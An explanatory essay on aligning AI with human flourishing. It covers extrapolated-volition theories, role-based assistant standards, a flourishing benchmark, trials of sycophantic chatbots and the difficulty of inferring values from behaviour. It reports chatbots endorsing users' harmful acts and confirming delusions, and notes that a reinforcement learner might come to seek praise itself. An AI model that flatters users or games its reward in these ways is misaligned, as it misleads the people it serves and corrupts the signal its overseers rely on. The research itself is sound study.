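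The informed Lonnie advises the real Lonnie rather than choosing for himself. He already knows everything, so he would have no use for a guidebook, but he might want the real Lonnie to buy one.

Yudkowsky proposed something similar for all of humanity, which he called coherent extrapolated volition. A superintelligence would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wish to be, taking into account how they would influence one another as they developed. It would then act where those wishes agreed. Suppose Fred says he wants to kill Steve because Steve is dangerous. The AI finds that Fred's real motive is hatred, that he believes hatred never justifies killing, and that he would be horrified by the plan if he became less hateful. On Yudkowsky's account, killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition.

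Yudkowsky put limits on the procedure. He wanted distant extrapolations, meaning those that would be hard to explain to the person as they are now, to have more power to prevent things than to start them. If the AI estimated an 80% chance that people's far wiser future selves would place enormous value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody today could understand, it should not fill everyone's life with cheesecake, but it probably should stop people from destroying the cheesecakes they have. If people's wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should suspend the attempt or call a programmer.

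Muehlhauser and Helm recommend this family of theories for powerful machines. They think extrapolation would leave room for moral progress and might remove contradictions from people's values. They also hope it would bring different people's values closer together. In their example, a man who wants to worship Jesus and another who wants to worship Allah learn that neither exists, and their desires converge to some degree. Many people would reject that supposed fact, and they might reasonably ask who decides what the better-informed person knows.

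The philosophers David Sobel and Connie Rosati have raised deeper objections. In 1994, Sobel argued that a fully informed person would have to know what each possible life is like from the inside, and that one mind may be unable to hold all this knowledge at once. Part of growing up in a closed religious community is not knowing how people live outside it, so someone who had already lived in a big city could not experience that community in the same way. The fully informed person might live each life in turn, forget it before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end. But she would then judge each life from a viewpoint that nobody living it had. She might even see her ordinary life as people now see life with severe brain damage, and wish it would end.

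Rosati argued in 1995 that acquiring so much information would change a person's character, and that the result would depend on how she acquired it. The actual person could ask why she should obey a stranger who developed from her. Yudkowsky recognised part of this problem. He wrote that different possible future versions of Fred would probably design different AIs, and he wondered whether today's Fred would recognise any of these future selves.

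These objections are weaker against modest corrections. Lonnie needs only one medical fact, and he will still recognize himself after learning it. The objections are stronger when someone is choosing between whole ways of life, which is also the kind of choice a superintelligence could influence most.

The lonely woman's case shows how much an informed-preference theory leaves for the machine's designers to decide. The following answers are invented, but a good enough predictor could get such answers right for a real person.

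| Version of her that the machine consults | What she would choose |
|---|---|
| As she is tonight | The chatbot until one in the morning |
| After reading an accurate forecast of a year of each | The choir on Thursdays and short chats on weekdays |
| After living through a year of each | The choir and no chatbot |
| After ten years in a convent | Prayer, with neither |

Prediction can show what each possible version of a person would want, but someone still has to decide which version to consult. Choosing the most informed version doesn't solve the problem, because a woman who spends ten years in a convent learns some things and forgets others.

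The AI could ask her which version she trusts. Yudkowsky allows for this by requiring the AI to extrapolate people's wishes as they would want. But the process has to start from the person as she is, so her present wishes would have authority over how the AI improved on them.

### The standards of a good assistant

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* accepts informed preferences as a partial answer, for cases where people change their minds because they learn something. People also change through drift, deliberate choice or upheaval. A man who never wanted children may become a father and find that his priorities have changed. He is not clearly better informed about what matters than he was before, so an AI that had served him for twenty years could not settle the conflict between his earlier and later preferences by following the better-informed ones. It could give each year's preferences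 a weight, but someone would have to choose the weights.

The paper therefore proposes that an AI follow standards suited to its social role. A general-purpose chatbot's role is to be an assistant. A good assistant admits uncertainty about what someone wants and doesn't pretend to know the best answer to a hard choice. It helps the person understand the options and leaves the decision to them. It respects the values behind a request, lets those values develop without manipulating them, and refuses to help harm other people.

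An assistant of this kind could tell the lonely woman that she asked for half an hour and has been talking for two hours. It could mention the choir, and it would let her continue if she still wanted to. It would not need a complete theory of what is good for her, which is a big advantage, because people who disagree about the good life can often agree about what a good nurse or teacher does.

The approach also offers a different account of how companies train chatbots with human ratings. Raters usually judge whether an answer is helpful, truthful or harmless, not which answer they would personally enjoy. According to the paper, the aim is therefore for the system to learn a standard from their ratings, not to satisfy the raters. How well the ratings capture that standard is a separate question.

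Choosing the role still means choosing values. A butler might bring a drinker his fifth whisky without comment, while a nurse would probably say something. The word "assistant" does not determine which of them a chatbot should resemble. Under the paper's proposal, the people a system affects would negotiate its standards. This may be fair, but the result would depend on who takes part and what they can demand.

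### Flourishing as something people do

Most of these proposals treat a good life as a result an AI could help bring about. In *After Orthogonality* (2026), an essay in the online AI magazine The Gradient, Peli Grietzer argues that a result is the wrong kind of target. Drawing on the ancient Greek idea of *eudaimonia*, or active flourishing, he argues that living well consists largely of doing things well, such as mathematics, friendship or art. His formula is "promote x x-ingly". For example, someone who cares about kindness tries to spread it by being kind, and would not threaten people to make them kinder.

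Suppose the chatbot could find the lonely woman a friend by secretly writing both women's messages until they met. This would work if the aim were to increase her number of friends. But the two women would have done little of what makes a friendship, such as choosing to confide in each other, and both would be mistaken about how it began. A friendly way to help would be to introduce them and leave the rest to them.

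Grietzer suggests a way to express this mathematically. An agent scores an action by adding two amounts: how kind the action is, up to a limit, and how much kindness it will lead to later, up to a lower limit. In the example below, the limits are 10 and 3.

| Action | Kindness of the act | Later kindness | Score with limits | Later kindness alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threaten people until they are kind | 0 | 100 | 0 + 3 = 3 | 100 |
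| Help a neighbour | 8 | 2 | 8 + 2 = 10 | 2 |

An agent that maximised later kindness would make the threats. With the limits, no amount of later kindness can outweigh a large difference in how kindly the agent acts now, though the agent may still accept a slightly less kind act to bring about more kindness later. A world model would help it estimate the later effects, but the designer sets the limits.

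The formula works only for activities in which doing something well tends to lead to more of it. Good mathematics often does, because it gives other mathematicians something to build on. But cruel acts can also spread cruelty, and Grietzer accepts that some bad practices promote themselves, so someone has to decide which practices are worth promoting. It is also unclear where a practice ends. An AI mathematician is presumably doing mathematics when it writes a proof, and perhaps when it opens a programming tool, but seizing the Earth's resources for more computing power shouldn't count. *Aligning to Virtues*, which is sympathetic to training AI in virtues, points out another drawback, which is that virtues give a system more leeway in its decisions and so make it harder to tell whether the training has worked.

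### Help that people have agreed to

In May 2026 a group that included researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic proposed making human flourishing a technical target for AI. Their paper, *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), compares most AI safety work to twentieth-century psychology, which mainly studied illness. A system can avoid every prohibited harm and still flatter its users or waste their time. The group wants developers to build support for flourishing into every stage, from the choice of training texts to tests that follow users for months.

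They recognise the danger of paternalism and reply that users should choose the aims. They contrast "consented guidance", in which someone authorises a system to help her pursue her own long-term goals, with "technocratic imposition", in which others define those goals for her. A good doctor's advice can go beyond what the patient asked for, but the patient makes the final decision. Unlike Yudkowsky's plan, the proposal doesn't assume that people's wishes would converge if they knew more.

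Consent helps less when someone's wishes conflict over time. Suppose the lonely woman tells her chatbot on Sunday to end every conversation at ten, then at ten on Tuesday tells it to keep talking. Both are stated wishes, but she seems to have made the first request to prevent herself from acting on the second. The chatbot might remind her of Sunday's instruction and then do as she says, or it might end the conversation and let her cancel the rule the next morning. Ending the conversation gives more authority to her calmer self. That may be what she wanted on Sunday, but on Tuesday she might say she was too strict with herself.

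Laukkonen and colleagues leave open when an AI may resist a user's stated preferences for the sake of her long-term flourishing, and who has the right to define flourishing. They also suggest favouring values that leave room for liberty and for different ways of life. Not everyone accepts that commitment, since some communities value obedience or a shared faith more. Laukkonen and colleagues acknowledge that, where values fundamentally conflict, designing an AI is "an inescapable exercise in normative choice".

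### Putting a number on a good life

Training or testing an AI for flourishing requires a way to measure it. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of 1,229 questions covering seven areas: character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health, finances, and faith and spirituality. Some questions have fixed answers, and others ask for advice, such as how to build good credit or what to do after damaging a neighbour's property. A language model acting as an expert grades the advice.

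The first six areas come from the work of Tyler VanderWeele, who directs Harvard's Human Flourishing Program. He regarded religious community as a route to flourishing but not as one of its components. Hilliard and colleagues added faith as a seventh area, partly because the Barna Group, which studies faith and culture, had found that people active in a church tend to flourish more in other ways. That finding could justify treating religion as a means to a good life, but giving it a separate score treats it as part of a good life, and many people would disagree that it is.

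Including faith makes a noticeable difference. OpenAI's o3 scored highest of the 28 models in the original test, with 72 out of 100. Its scores for the seven areas ranged from 43 for faith to 88 for finances. Without faith, the same method would have given it about 78.

That method is the geometric mean, which multiplies the seven scores and takes the seventh root. It penalises a low score in any area more than an ordinary average does, so applied to people, it would favour balanced lives. Someone who scored 90 in six areas and 10 in the seventh would have an ordinary average of about 79 and a geometric mean of about 66. Someone who scored 70 in every area would have 70 on both, so only the geometric mean ranks the second life higher. A monk with no money, or an artist with few friends, might object to that ranking.

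The rubric for grading advice involves more such choices. It has 25 weighted yes-or-no questions, with a stated maximum total of 32.5. An answer earns 1 point for considering long-term effects, which was the centre of Hibbard's argument. It can earn up to 12 points for referring to the principles of the relevant area and agreeing with most of them. It earns 1 point for strongly encouraging the user to act in line with that area, and loses 100 if it would promote harmful behaviour. When the area is faith, encouragement that pleases one user might seem like preaching to another.

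Even the questions with fixed answers rely on contested standards. More than a fifth of the benchmark consists of questions about which of two short scenarios describe something clearly wrong by the ordinary moral standards of the United States in 2020. Hilliard and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may favour Western values, and they plan to ask human experts to improve it. Experts could make the grading more consistent, but they would still have to decide how much weight to give faith, money and friendship.

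The benchmark grades each answer as soon as the model has written it. Hilliard and colleagues point out that learning whether people flourish after following the advice would require a long-term study.

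## How far approval in the moment departs from long-term good

Nobody has yet followed chatbot users long enough to learn whether they flourish, but several teams have compared what users like at the time with how they fare minutes or weeks later. If the two usually match, a machine trained to please people will serve them fairly well even with little foresight, but if they often differ, it could become excellent at predicting approval and still harm its users.

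### Advice that takes the user's side

Sycophancy could win approval in the moment while doing long-term harm, because people enjoy agreement and may act badly as a result. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 language models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. They took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all these posters to be in the wrong, but on average the models sided with them 51% of the time. When users described harmful or dishonest acts, such as copying a supervisor's signature onto a piece of work, the models endorsed the act 47% of the time.

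The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 participants recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot that either endorsed their behaviour or disapproved of it. After eight turns, those whose behaviour it had endorsed rated themselves about 1 point more in the right on a 7-point scale. They were also about half a point, or 10%, less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In the other two experiments, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel from the forum and read a single reply. Endorsement made them 28% less willing to repair the relationship in one experiment and 21% less willing in the other.

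Participants nevertheless rated the quality of the endorsing replies 9% to 15% higher, and in the live conversations they were 13% more likely to say they would come back. Participants who believed a person had written the reply thought more highly of it than those who believed an AI had, but were influenced by it no more.

This is good evidence that people give high ratings to advice that makes them less conciliatory, but weaker evidence that the advice harms them. Cheng and colleagues measured intentions within minutes, so they do not know who went on to apologise or whether it helped. Some participants in the live experiment may have been right about their own quarrel, and a person who has been bullied may be better off not apologising. The experiments also had no neutral chatbot, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. Part of the difference may therefore come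 from criticism making people more contrite.

Reddit is also a questionable standard for good advice. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), experts ranked language models' answers above top-voted Reddit answers overall, including for effectiveness and warmth. However, the experts judged the text of the advice, not what happened to anyone who took it.

### Three weeks with an agreeable chatbot

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) added a neutral chatbot and followed people for longer. Their main trial had 1,364 participants in the United States. Over three weeks, most had 12 conversations about personal dilemmas with a chatbot that agreed with them, one that set out several perspectives without taking sides, or one that challenged them. A fourth group had no chatbot. The researchers chose topics on which agreement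 could be harmful, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship.

People with the agreeable chatbot found their conversations more helpful than the neutral group did, and felt better after them. But they were less satisfied with their social lives away from the chatbot, scoring 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the agreeable group was about as satisfied as someone at the 42nd percentile of the neutral group.

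The two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people, and their emotional well-being did not differ measurably. Ibrahim and colleagues think the agreeable chatbot changed what people compared their friends with. Participants in the neutral group felt better understood by the people in their lives than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points, compared with 0.13 points in the agreeable group.

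In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three styles without knowing which was which. When asked which chatbot they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the agreeable one, compared with the third expected by chance. They said that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than people who chose another style to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. So they preferred it at least partly because they wanted to feel understood, not just because they misjudged its advice. Feeling understood is worth something, but the trial suggests that getting it from an agreeable chatbot has a small downside that people would not have noticed when choosing.

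Ibrahim and colleagues also tested whether a single conversation with an agreeable chatbot made people think worse of someone they had quarrelled with. Among 1,099 participants, those who talked to the agreeable chatbot blamed the other person no more than those who talked to a neutral one. This fits the suspicion that disapproval caused some of the effect in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, though the two teams asked different questions.

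### What users rate highly outside the laboratory

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could lead users to form false beliefs, make moral judgements that were not really their own, or act against their values. Severe cases were rare. The most common was a severe risk of false belief, as when Claude confirmed a user's delusion, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind.

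The team also classified more than 500,000 other conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. For all three kinds of risk, conversations with a moderate or severe risk received a higher share of thumbs up than the average conversation.

The ratings were different when the conversation showed signs that harm had already happened. Some users had sent a partner or relative a message the chatbot wrote, then regretted it because it didn't sound like them. Users gave far fewer thumbs up than average to conversations in which they had acted against their values in this way, but still gave more than average to those in which they had come to believe something false.

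Asking people to rate a chatbot's advice again later would correct only some of the ratings. People can mark down advice they have come to regret, but someone who still wrongly believes that his neighbours are spying on him will remain grateful to the chatbot that agreed.

The ratings cannot show that users liked these conversations because of the risky behaviour. People who want a chatbot to agree with them may be easier to please than people who want working code, although the pattern held within each subject area. The team also did not know how the same users would have rated a more careful answer, and people who rate conversations may be unusual.

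Sharma and colleagues also tested whether training would pass on the preference for disempowering answers that users' ratings seemed to show. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite such answers, such as a request for a verdict on the user's partner, and generated 32 answers to each. A preference model, the kind of model that supplies the reward in RLHF, then chose among them. Anthropic had trained this one to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Giving it more answers to choose from did not much change how often it chose a disempowering one. It did not favour disempowering answers as strongly as users seemed to, but it did not select against them either.

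### When the conversation feels worse, or really helps

Approval can also mislead in the other direction. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, ran a trial with 2,302 people in the United Kingdom. Most spent 20 minutes talking to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, about a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. Immediately afterwards, the first group scored slightly lower than the hobby group, by 0.09 points, on a combined measure of mood and well-being. Two to three weeks later, the difference was 0.02 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

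A chatbot rewarded for its users' mood at the end of a conversation would therefore learn to change the subject to hobbies, even though people who discussed their problems were no worse off a few weeks later. They were no better off either, although 76% of them said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 60% of the hobby group. People who followed advice reported larger gains in well-being than people who did not, but this was just as true of advice about hobbies. People who are ready to change something may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better.

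People were about as willing to follow advice with serious consequences as advice with trivial ones, at rates above 60% for both. Little of the advice was bad, though this willingness would be alarming if it were. A filter blocked potentially harmful messages, but even without it, fewer than 1% of participants would have seen one.

The figures for following advice are self-reported, and people may exaggerate. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants with a chance of winning £97 discussed how much to give to a malaria charity if they won. They preferred advice from an AI to advice from another person, but neither kind of advice changed how much they gave. People can also be selective about which advice they follow. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which people seldom adopted an AI's moral advice when it gave bad reasons.

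The trial by Luettgau and colleagues had no group without a chatbot, so both kinds of conversation may have helped a little, or neither may have. It also tested only one conversation per person. Advice might be valuable without making anyone measurably happier within three weeks. For example, someone who leaves a bad job may be anxious for months before feeling glad they left.

Short-term results for loneliness are more encouraging. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, reports that in experiments lasting up to a week, talking to an AI companion temporarily relieved loneliness. It helped more than watching YouTube and about as much as talking to a human stranger, apparently because people felt heard. In another study, texting daily with a randomly chosen peer reduced loneliness more than texting daily with a chatbot, but the human pairs had met briefly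 beforehand.

A chatbot designed to improve people's lives may do somewhat better than one designed to be liked. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a randomised trial at several universities, tested a well-being app for students. Students with the app became slightly less lonely than those without it and felt a slightly stronger sense of belonging. The standardised effects were only 0.03 and 0.04, so an individual student would probably not notice them.

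A four-week trial by Fang and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that whatever holds people's attention must be bad for them. Participants assigned a chatbot with an emotionally expressive voice used it for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for those who typed. After the researchers adjusted for time spent, the voice group ended the month slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than the typists. That adjustment makes the comparison harder to interpret, because the voice itself affected how long people talked. The advantage also faded among people who talked for longer.

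The same trial assigned some participants to talk with the chatbot about personal matters, such as what they were grateful for. They ended up slightly lonelier than participants who chose their own topics, but less dependent on the chatbot. To judge which kind of conversation was better for participants, a designer would have to decide how much each result matters.

### The argument that alignment is short-sighted

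In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, six researchers at Google (Denton, Davani et al., 2026) combine evidence of this kind into a general criticism of how developers train chatbots. They argue that methods such as RLHF assume that the answers people like in the moment will also be good for them, and for society, later on. They call the resulting neglect of later consequences "alignment myopia" and group its possible harms under four aspects of well-being. The table gives examples of each, and separates harms for which they cite some evidence from harms that they or their sources only predict.

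| Aspect of well-being | Immediate benefit | Harm with some evidence | Conjecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive capacity | Less effort, faster work | Cancer specialists gradually lost expertise over a year of using AI | Society's shared stock of knowledge shrinks |
| Social health | Company, practice for difficult conversations | People become less willing to repair a quarrel | Norms of give and take weaken |
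| Affective well-being (emotions and mood) | Comfort at any hour | Heavier users are more emotionally dependent on the chatbot | Communities lose the habit of grieving or protesting together |
| Identity and agency | A private place to explore who one is | People's view of their own personality drifts towards the chatbot's | Workers whose skills AI devalues suffer wider dehumanisation |

Even the evidence in the third column is uneven. The study of cancer specialists lasted a year, which is long for this field. But handing skilled work to an AI could erode a doctor's expertise even if the AI had not been trained on ratings. Heavy use is correlated with dependence, but this may be because dependent people use chatbots more.

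Some of the paper's warnings go further than the studies it cites for them. It cites Fang and colleagues among its sources for long-term social withdrawal and for severe distress at separation from a chatbot. Their trial lasted four weeks, which is too short to show long-term withdrawal, and after the first week the average participant scored only 1.45 for emotional dependence on a scale from 1 to 5. The paper also cites Ibrahim and colleagues on dissatisfaction with human contact, but they found no fall in the time people spent with others.

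The diagnosis is right only if users like behaviour that harms them, training reinforces that behaviour because users like it, and repeated use does lasting damage. The evidence that users like flattering and overconfident answers is strong, since it comes from both controlled experiments and ordinary use. It is less clear how much training on ratings contributes to sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues think such training has probably already made models more sycophantic, but the preference model that Sharma and colleagues tested neither increased nor reduced it. The evidence of lasting damage is weakest, because the effects in randomised trials are small and nobody has followed the participants for long.

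Denton and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They write that training is only one cause of the harms they describe, and that a change in someone's life is hard to trace to a particular habit of a chatbot. They also do not want developers to replace people's immediate preferences with a single fixed idea of their welfare. They ask instead for a way to turn evidence about long-term effects into training goals, which would require much more such evidence than exists.

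### What a few weeks cannot reveal

A small effect measured after three weeks could later grow, level off or fade. In the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, an agreeable chatbot lowered participants' satisfaction with other people by 0.19 points in three weeks. If the same loss recurred every three weeks, someone who started at 5.7 out of 7 would be at about 2.4 after a year. If they adjusted to the chatbot and the loss happened only once, they would be at 5.5. They might even recover after the novelty wore off. Ibrahim and colleagues say they don't know whether the effects would grow or level off.

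We also learn little from the trials about people like the woman who talks to her chatbot until one in the morning. The heaviest user in the trial by Fang and colleagues averaged 28 minutes a day. It would be hard to justify assigning lonely people to four hours a night to see whether it hurt them, so evidence on such heavy use comes mainly from people who chose it. The year-long survey by Zhang and colleagues followed such people, but it could not separate the chatbot's effects from their reasons for turning to it.

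Rare harms are also easy to miss. Dividing 1,364 people into four groups leaves about 341 in each. If a chatbot caused a breakdown in one user in a thousand, a group of that size would probably have no cases, but 100 million users would have about 100,000.

Chatbots also change faster than researchers can study them. Luettgau, Fang, Ibrahim and their colleagues all used versions of GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024 and has since replaced. In the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, the chatbot retained nothing from earlier conversations. One with a record of three years of a person's worries might be much better at helping her, or much harder for her to stop using. A trial that changes the habits of a few hundred people also cannot show what happens when most of their friends have the same habit.

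These gaps limit machines too. Hibbard's machine was supposed to learn which of its actions made people happy in the long run. A model trained on today's records would have billions of immediate reactions to learn from, but very few reliable accounts of how people's lives went afterwards. It could partly fill this gap with biographies, medical studies and writing about loneliness, but none of these describe how people fare after talking to a chatbot for a decade.

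A company could collect better evidence by inviting people who already talk to a chatbot for hours to join a trial. It could randomly give half of them a less flattering version and follow both groups for several years, without asking anyone to use the chatbot more.

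## Whether the right goal can be read out of an accurate model of people

A trial like that would teach a machine how different chatbots affect people's lives. Hibbard expected a good enough predictor to also learn what people value. In April 2012 he told Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, that human values are part of the world, so a complete model of the world includes a model of them.

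He wanted a machine to do this job because people do it badly. Hibbard (2012), in *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, compares values to language. Translation programs that followed rules written by expert linguists were not very accurate, while programs that learned statistically from large samples of real language did better. He thought a powerful learner might pick up people's values in the same way, even though nobody can write them down accurately. *What is ambitious value learning?* gives a name to the general plan of learning an explicit utility function from human behaviour for an AI to maximise. (A utility function scores outcomes or whole histories, much as a reward function scores states.)

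Muehlhauser agreed that a machine capable of destroying humanity could learn what humans value, but replied that it would not necessarily be motivated to act on that knowledge. Hibbard's plan therefore works only if an accurate model of people is enough to identify what they value and designers can make those values the machine's own goal.

### Three readings of one smoker

Suppose a man smokes every day but says he wants to quit, and a machine can predict every cigarette he will ever light. To learn what he values, the machine has to infer it from what he does. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this problem has no unique answer.

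They explain behaviour with two things. The man's reward function, R, represents what he wants. His planner, p, turns those wants into actions, and it includes all his impatience, forgetfulness and bad habits. Together they produce his policy, π (pi), which is what he would do in every possible situation:

> p(R) = π

The machine knows π and has to find both p and R. This is like knowing that two numbers multiply to 12 and having to name them. At least three pairs fit the smoker:

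- He is a rational lover of smoking, who enjoys cigarettes, doesn't mind the risk and does what is best by his own standards.
- He is a weak-willed lover of health, who would be better off by his own standards if he quit but gives in to the craving.
- He is a perfectly perverse hater of smoking, who always does whatever he wants least.

Some invented numbers show how closely these can match. Not smoking is worth 0 to all three men. The lover of smoking gets 1 point of pleasure from a cigarette, minus its price. The weak-willed man gets 2 points of pleasure and later loses 4 points of health, but he counts only a quarter of that loss when he chooses. The perverse man loses 1 point by smoking and, because all his wants are reversed, enjoys losing money.

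| Reading | Value of a cigarette that costs 0.5 | Value of a cigarette that costs 1.5 | How he chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational lover of smoking | 0.5 | −0.5 | Takes the better option |
| Weak-willed lover of health | −2.5, but feels like 0.5 | −3.5, but feels like −0.5 | Takes what feels better now |
| Perverse hater of smoking | −0.5 | 0.5 | Takes the worse option |

All three smoke at the lower price and stop at the higher one, so the machine could not tell them apart by watching how the man responds to a tax. His words don't settle the matter either, because speech is also behavior, and all three say they want to quit. The weak-willed man means it. The lover of smoking says it to avoid a lecture from his wife. The perverse man would enjoy the lecture and says it to deprive himself of it.

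A machine trying to help would treat the three men differently. It would find cheaper cigarettes for the man who loves smoking, help the weak-willed man quit, and take away the perverse man's cigarettes and savings.

### Why more data and simpler explanations do not help

Suppose the man could have any of three reward functions. He has four possible policies, because he can either smoke or abstain at each of two prices. A planner assigns a policy to each reward function, so there are 4³ = 64 planners and 3 × 64 = 192 pairs of a planner and a reward function. Once the machine knows his policy, only 48 pairs still fit, and each reward function appears in exactly 16 of them. If all the pairs were equally likely at the start, the machine has learned nothing about what he wants.

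Armstrong and Mindermann prove more generally that for any policy and any reward function, some planner maps that reward function to that policy. The proof is short because the planner can ignore the reward function and always produce that policy.

The machine can't make itself safe by hedging either. Suppose outcomes score between −1 and 1, and the machine must either supply the man's cigarettes or help him quit. If it makes the wrong choice, it may score −1 when it could have scored 1, a loss of 2. If it tosses a coin, it may still lose 1 on average. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, in general, whatever the machine does, some reward function that fits the man's behaviour makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

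When explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. By that measure, some of the simplest pairs are absurd. In one, the man wants nothing and his planner just reproduces what he does. In another, he always wants exactly what he is about to do, so even when he relapses he is doing what he wants. The program for each of these pairs is only slightly longer than the shortest program for the policy itself, and no pair's program can be much shorter than the policy's, since every pair generates the policy.

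A sensible pair also has to record which of his actions are mistakes and how bad they are, which is probably a lot of information. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of one person's irrationality would contain many details like this.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last claim without proving it, and their results about simplicity assume a reasonable choice of programming language. But the problem of the perverse smoker doesn't depend on sensible pairs being complicated. A programmer can turn the lover of smoking into the perverse hater by reversing the sign of everything the man wants and making his planner reverse it back. The two changes leave his behaviour the same and make the program only slightly longer. A preference for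 simplicity therefore cannot distinguish a man's values from their exact opposites.

Hibbard could answer that a complete model of the world includes the man's brain as well as his behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that this might help. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house and would lose only if he had four tens, but he is betting very confidently. She stays in. She may want the money and judge from the cards that she will win, or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win and judge from his confidence that he will. Someone who could follow the steps of her reasoning could tell which.

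They would first need to know which step was about the cards and which was about Bob, and the steps in a brain aren't labeled. A scan of the smoker's brain might show one process that responds strongly to nicotine and another that becomes active when he talks about his lungs. Someone would still have to decide whether the response to nicotine is one of his desires or a fault in how he pursues them.

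### The assumptions that break the tie

People constantly judge what others want, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some "normative assumptions" that they cannot have learned from observation alone. These are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour.

One such assumption is that people generally do things because they want to. It rules out the perverse smoker, and hardly anyone would object to it. Some philosophers would say it is part of what "wanting" means. But the machine could not have learned it from evidence, even a full history of human evolution. Natural selection acts on behaviour, so a creature that hated food and perversely ate it would survive as well as one that liked food.

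It is harder to decide whether the smoker loves smoking or loves health but is weak-willed, and the choice matters more in practice. One designer could assume that what he says calmly about his life is a better guide to his wants than what he does with a cigarette in reach. Another could assume that what people buy shows what they want better than what they say. The two designers can agree on every prediction about him and still disagree about whether his craving is one of his wants or an obstacle to them, because that is partly a judgement about which side of him deserves authority.

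What the smoker says he wants may also be a poor guide to his values. *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* argues that people have only a best guess at their own values, which they revise with experience. Someone may pursue a goal for years and then decide it was a social script. The smoker may say he wants to quit because everyone around him says smokers should. His other values could help show whether he really wants to. If he loves his small children, he probably wants to live to see them grow up, but this inference assumes that his values are consistent with one another.

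Armstrong and Mindermann describe their result as an instance of Hume's claim that facts alone cannot establish what ought to be. They also give evidence that people's assumptions vary. One study found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and in another, the order of survey questions changed what people said about their own values.

The result means that Hibbard's remark is incomplete. The machine's model may contain everything about the smoker, including whatever his values consist of, but the machine also needs a way to recognise those values. Current methods can still infer goals from behaviour on many well-defined tasks, and Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few simple assumptions and enough data could make much more possible.

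Even if the machine recognised them correctly, that would not determine how it should treat him. If it concludes that he is weak-willed and then maximises his reward, it will gain by making the decision for him. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their mathematics doesn't yet include anything like self-determination.

### What text adds to behaviour

Large language models make Hibbard's remark seem more plausible. If someone describes the smoker to a model and asks whether he really wants to quit, it will probably answer as a sensible friend would. It has learned from novels, advice columns and medical leaflets, which often describe smokers like him as addicted and almost never as perverse haters of smoking.

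Writing is also behaviour, so the theorem still applies. Every book could, in principle, be the work of a perverse author who recommends the opposite of what he values. But a model can learn much more in practice from text than from a record of cigarettes, because text is full of people's judgements about each other's behaviour. To predict how a story about a relapse continues, a model has to learn which actions readers will see as mistakes. It can therefore learn many shared assumptions that no programmer has written down.

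An accurate model of people learns their views about flourishing as facts about what people think. It also learns how a tobacco company would describe a smoker, perhaps as an adult making a free choice. Where nearly everyone agrees, a designer can reasonably tell a machine to adopt the common view. Where people disagree, such as about whether a man of ninety should give up his pipe, the designer has to decide whose views count or how to combine them. Most writing is also about familiar kinds of life, and few people have written about whether a woman can flourish after a machine has altered her brain to make her enjoy solitude.

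In 2008 Yudkowsky argued that the real problem in building a friendly AI is communication, because no training data can fully convey the boundaries of a category such as "good". Language models have since learned vague human categories better than many people expected at the time. Some of his defenders reply that he never doubted that a superintelligence would understand human values, only that it would care about them. But if a machine learns a good concept of human welfare while its designers can still change what it pursues, they may be able to use that concept as its goal. Daniel Dewey, Hibbard and Steven Byrnes have each proposed a way to turn something a machine has learned into its goal.

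### Dewey's value learner

*Learning What to Value* (Dewey, 2011) starts from the problem that a reinforcement learner's goal is the reward itself, not what its designers meant the reward to stand for. *Superintelligence 21* suggests that if a machine's owner often praises its actions as "friendly", a reinforcement learner might come to want to hear that word as often as possible, while a value learner would treat it as a clue about its goal.

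Dewey's value learner doesn't know its utility function. It begins with a pool of candidates, and its designers give it a rule for how observations change the probability of each one. As *Value learners & wireheading* explains, it then considers every possible future, scores each with the candidates as it would weigh them if that future came about, and picks the action with the highest expected score:

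> best action = the a that maximises Σₕ P(h | a) Σᵤ P(U | h) · U(h)

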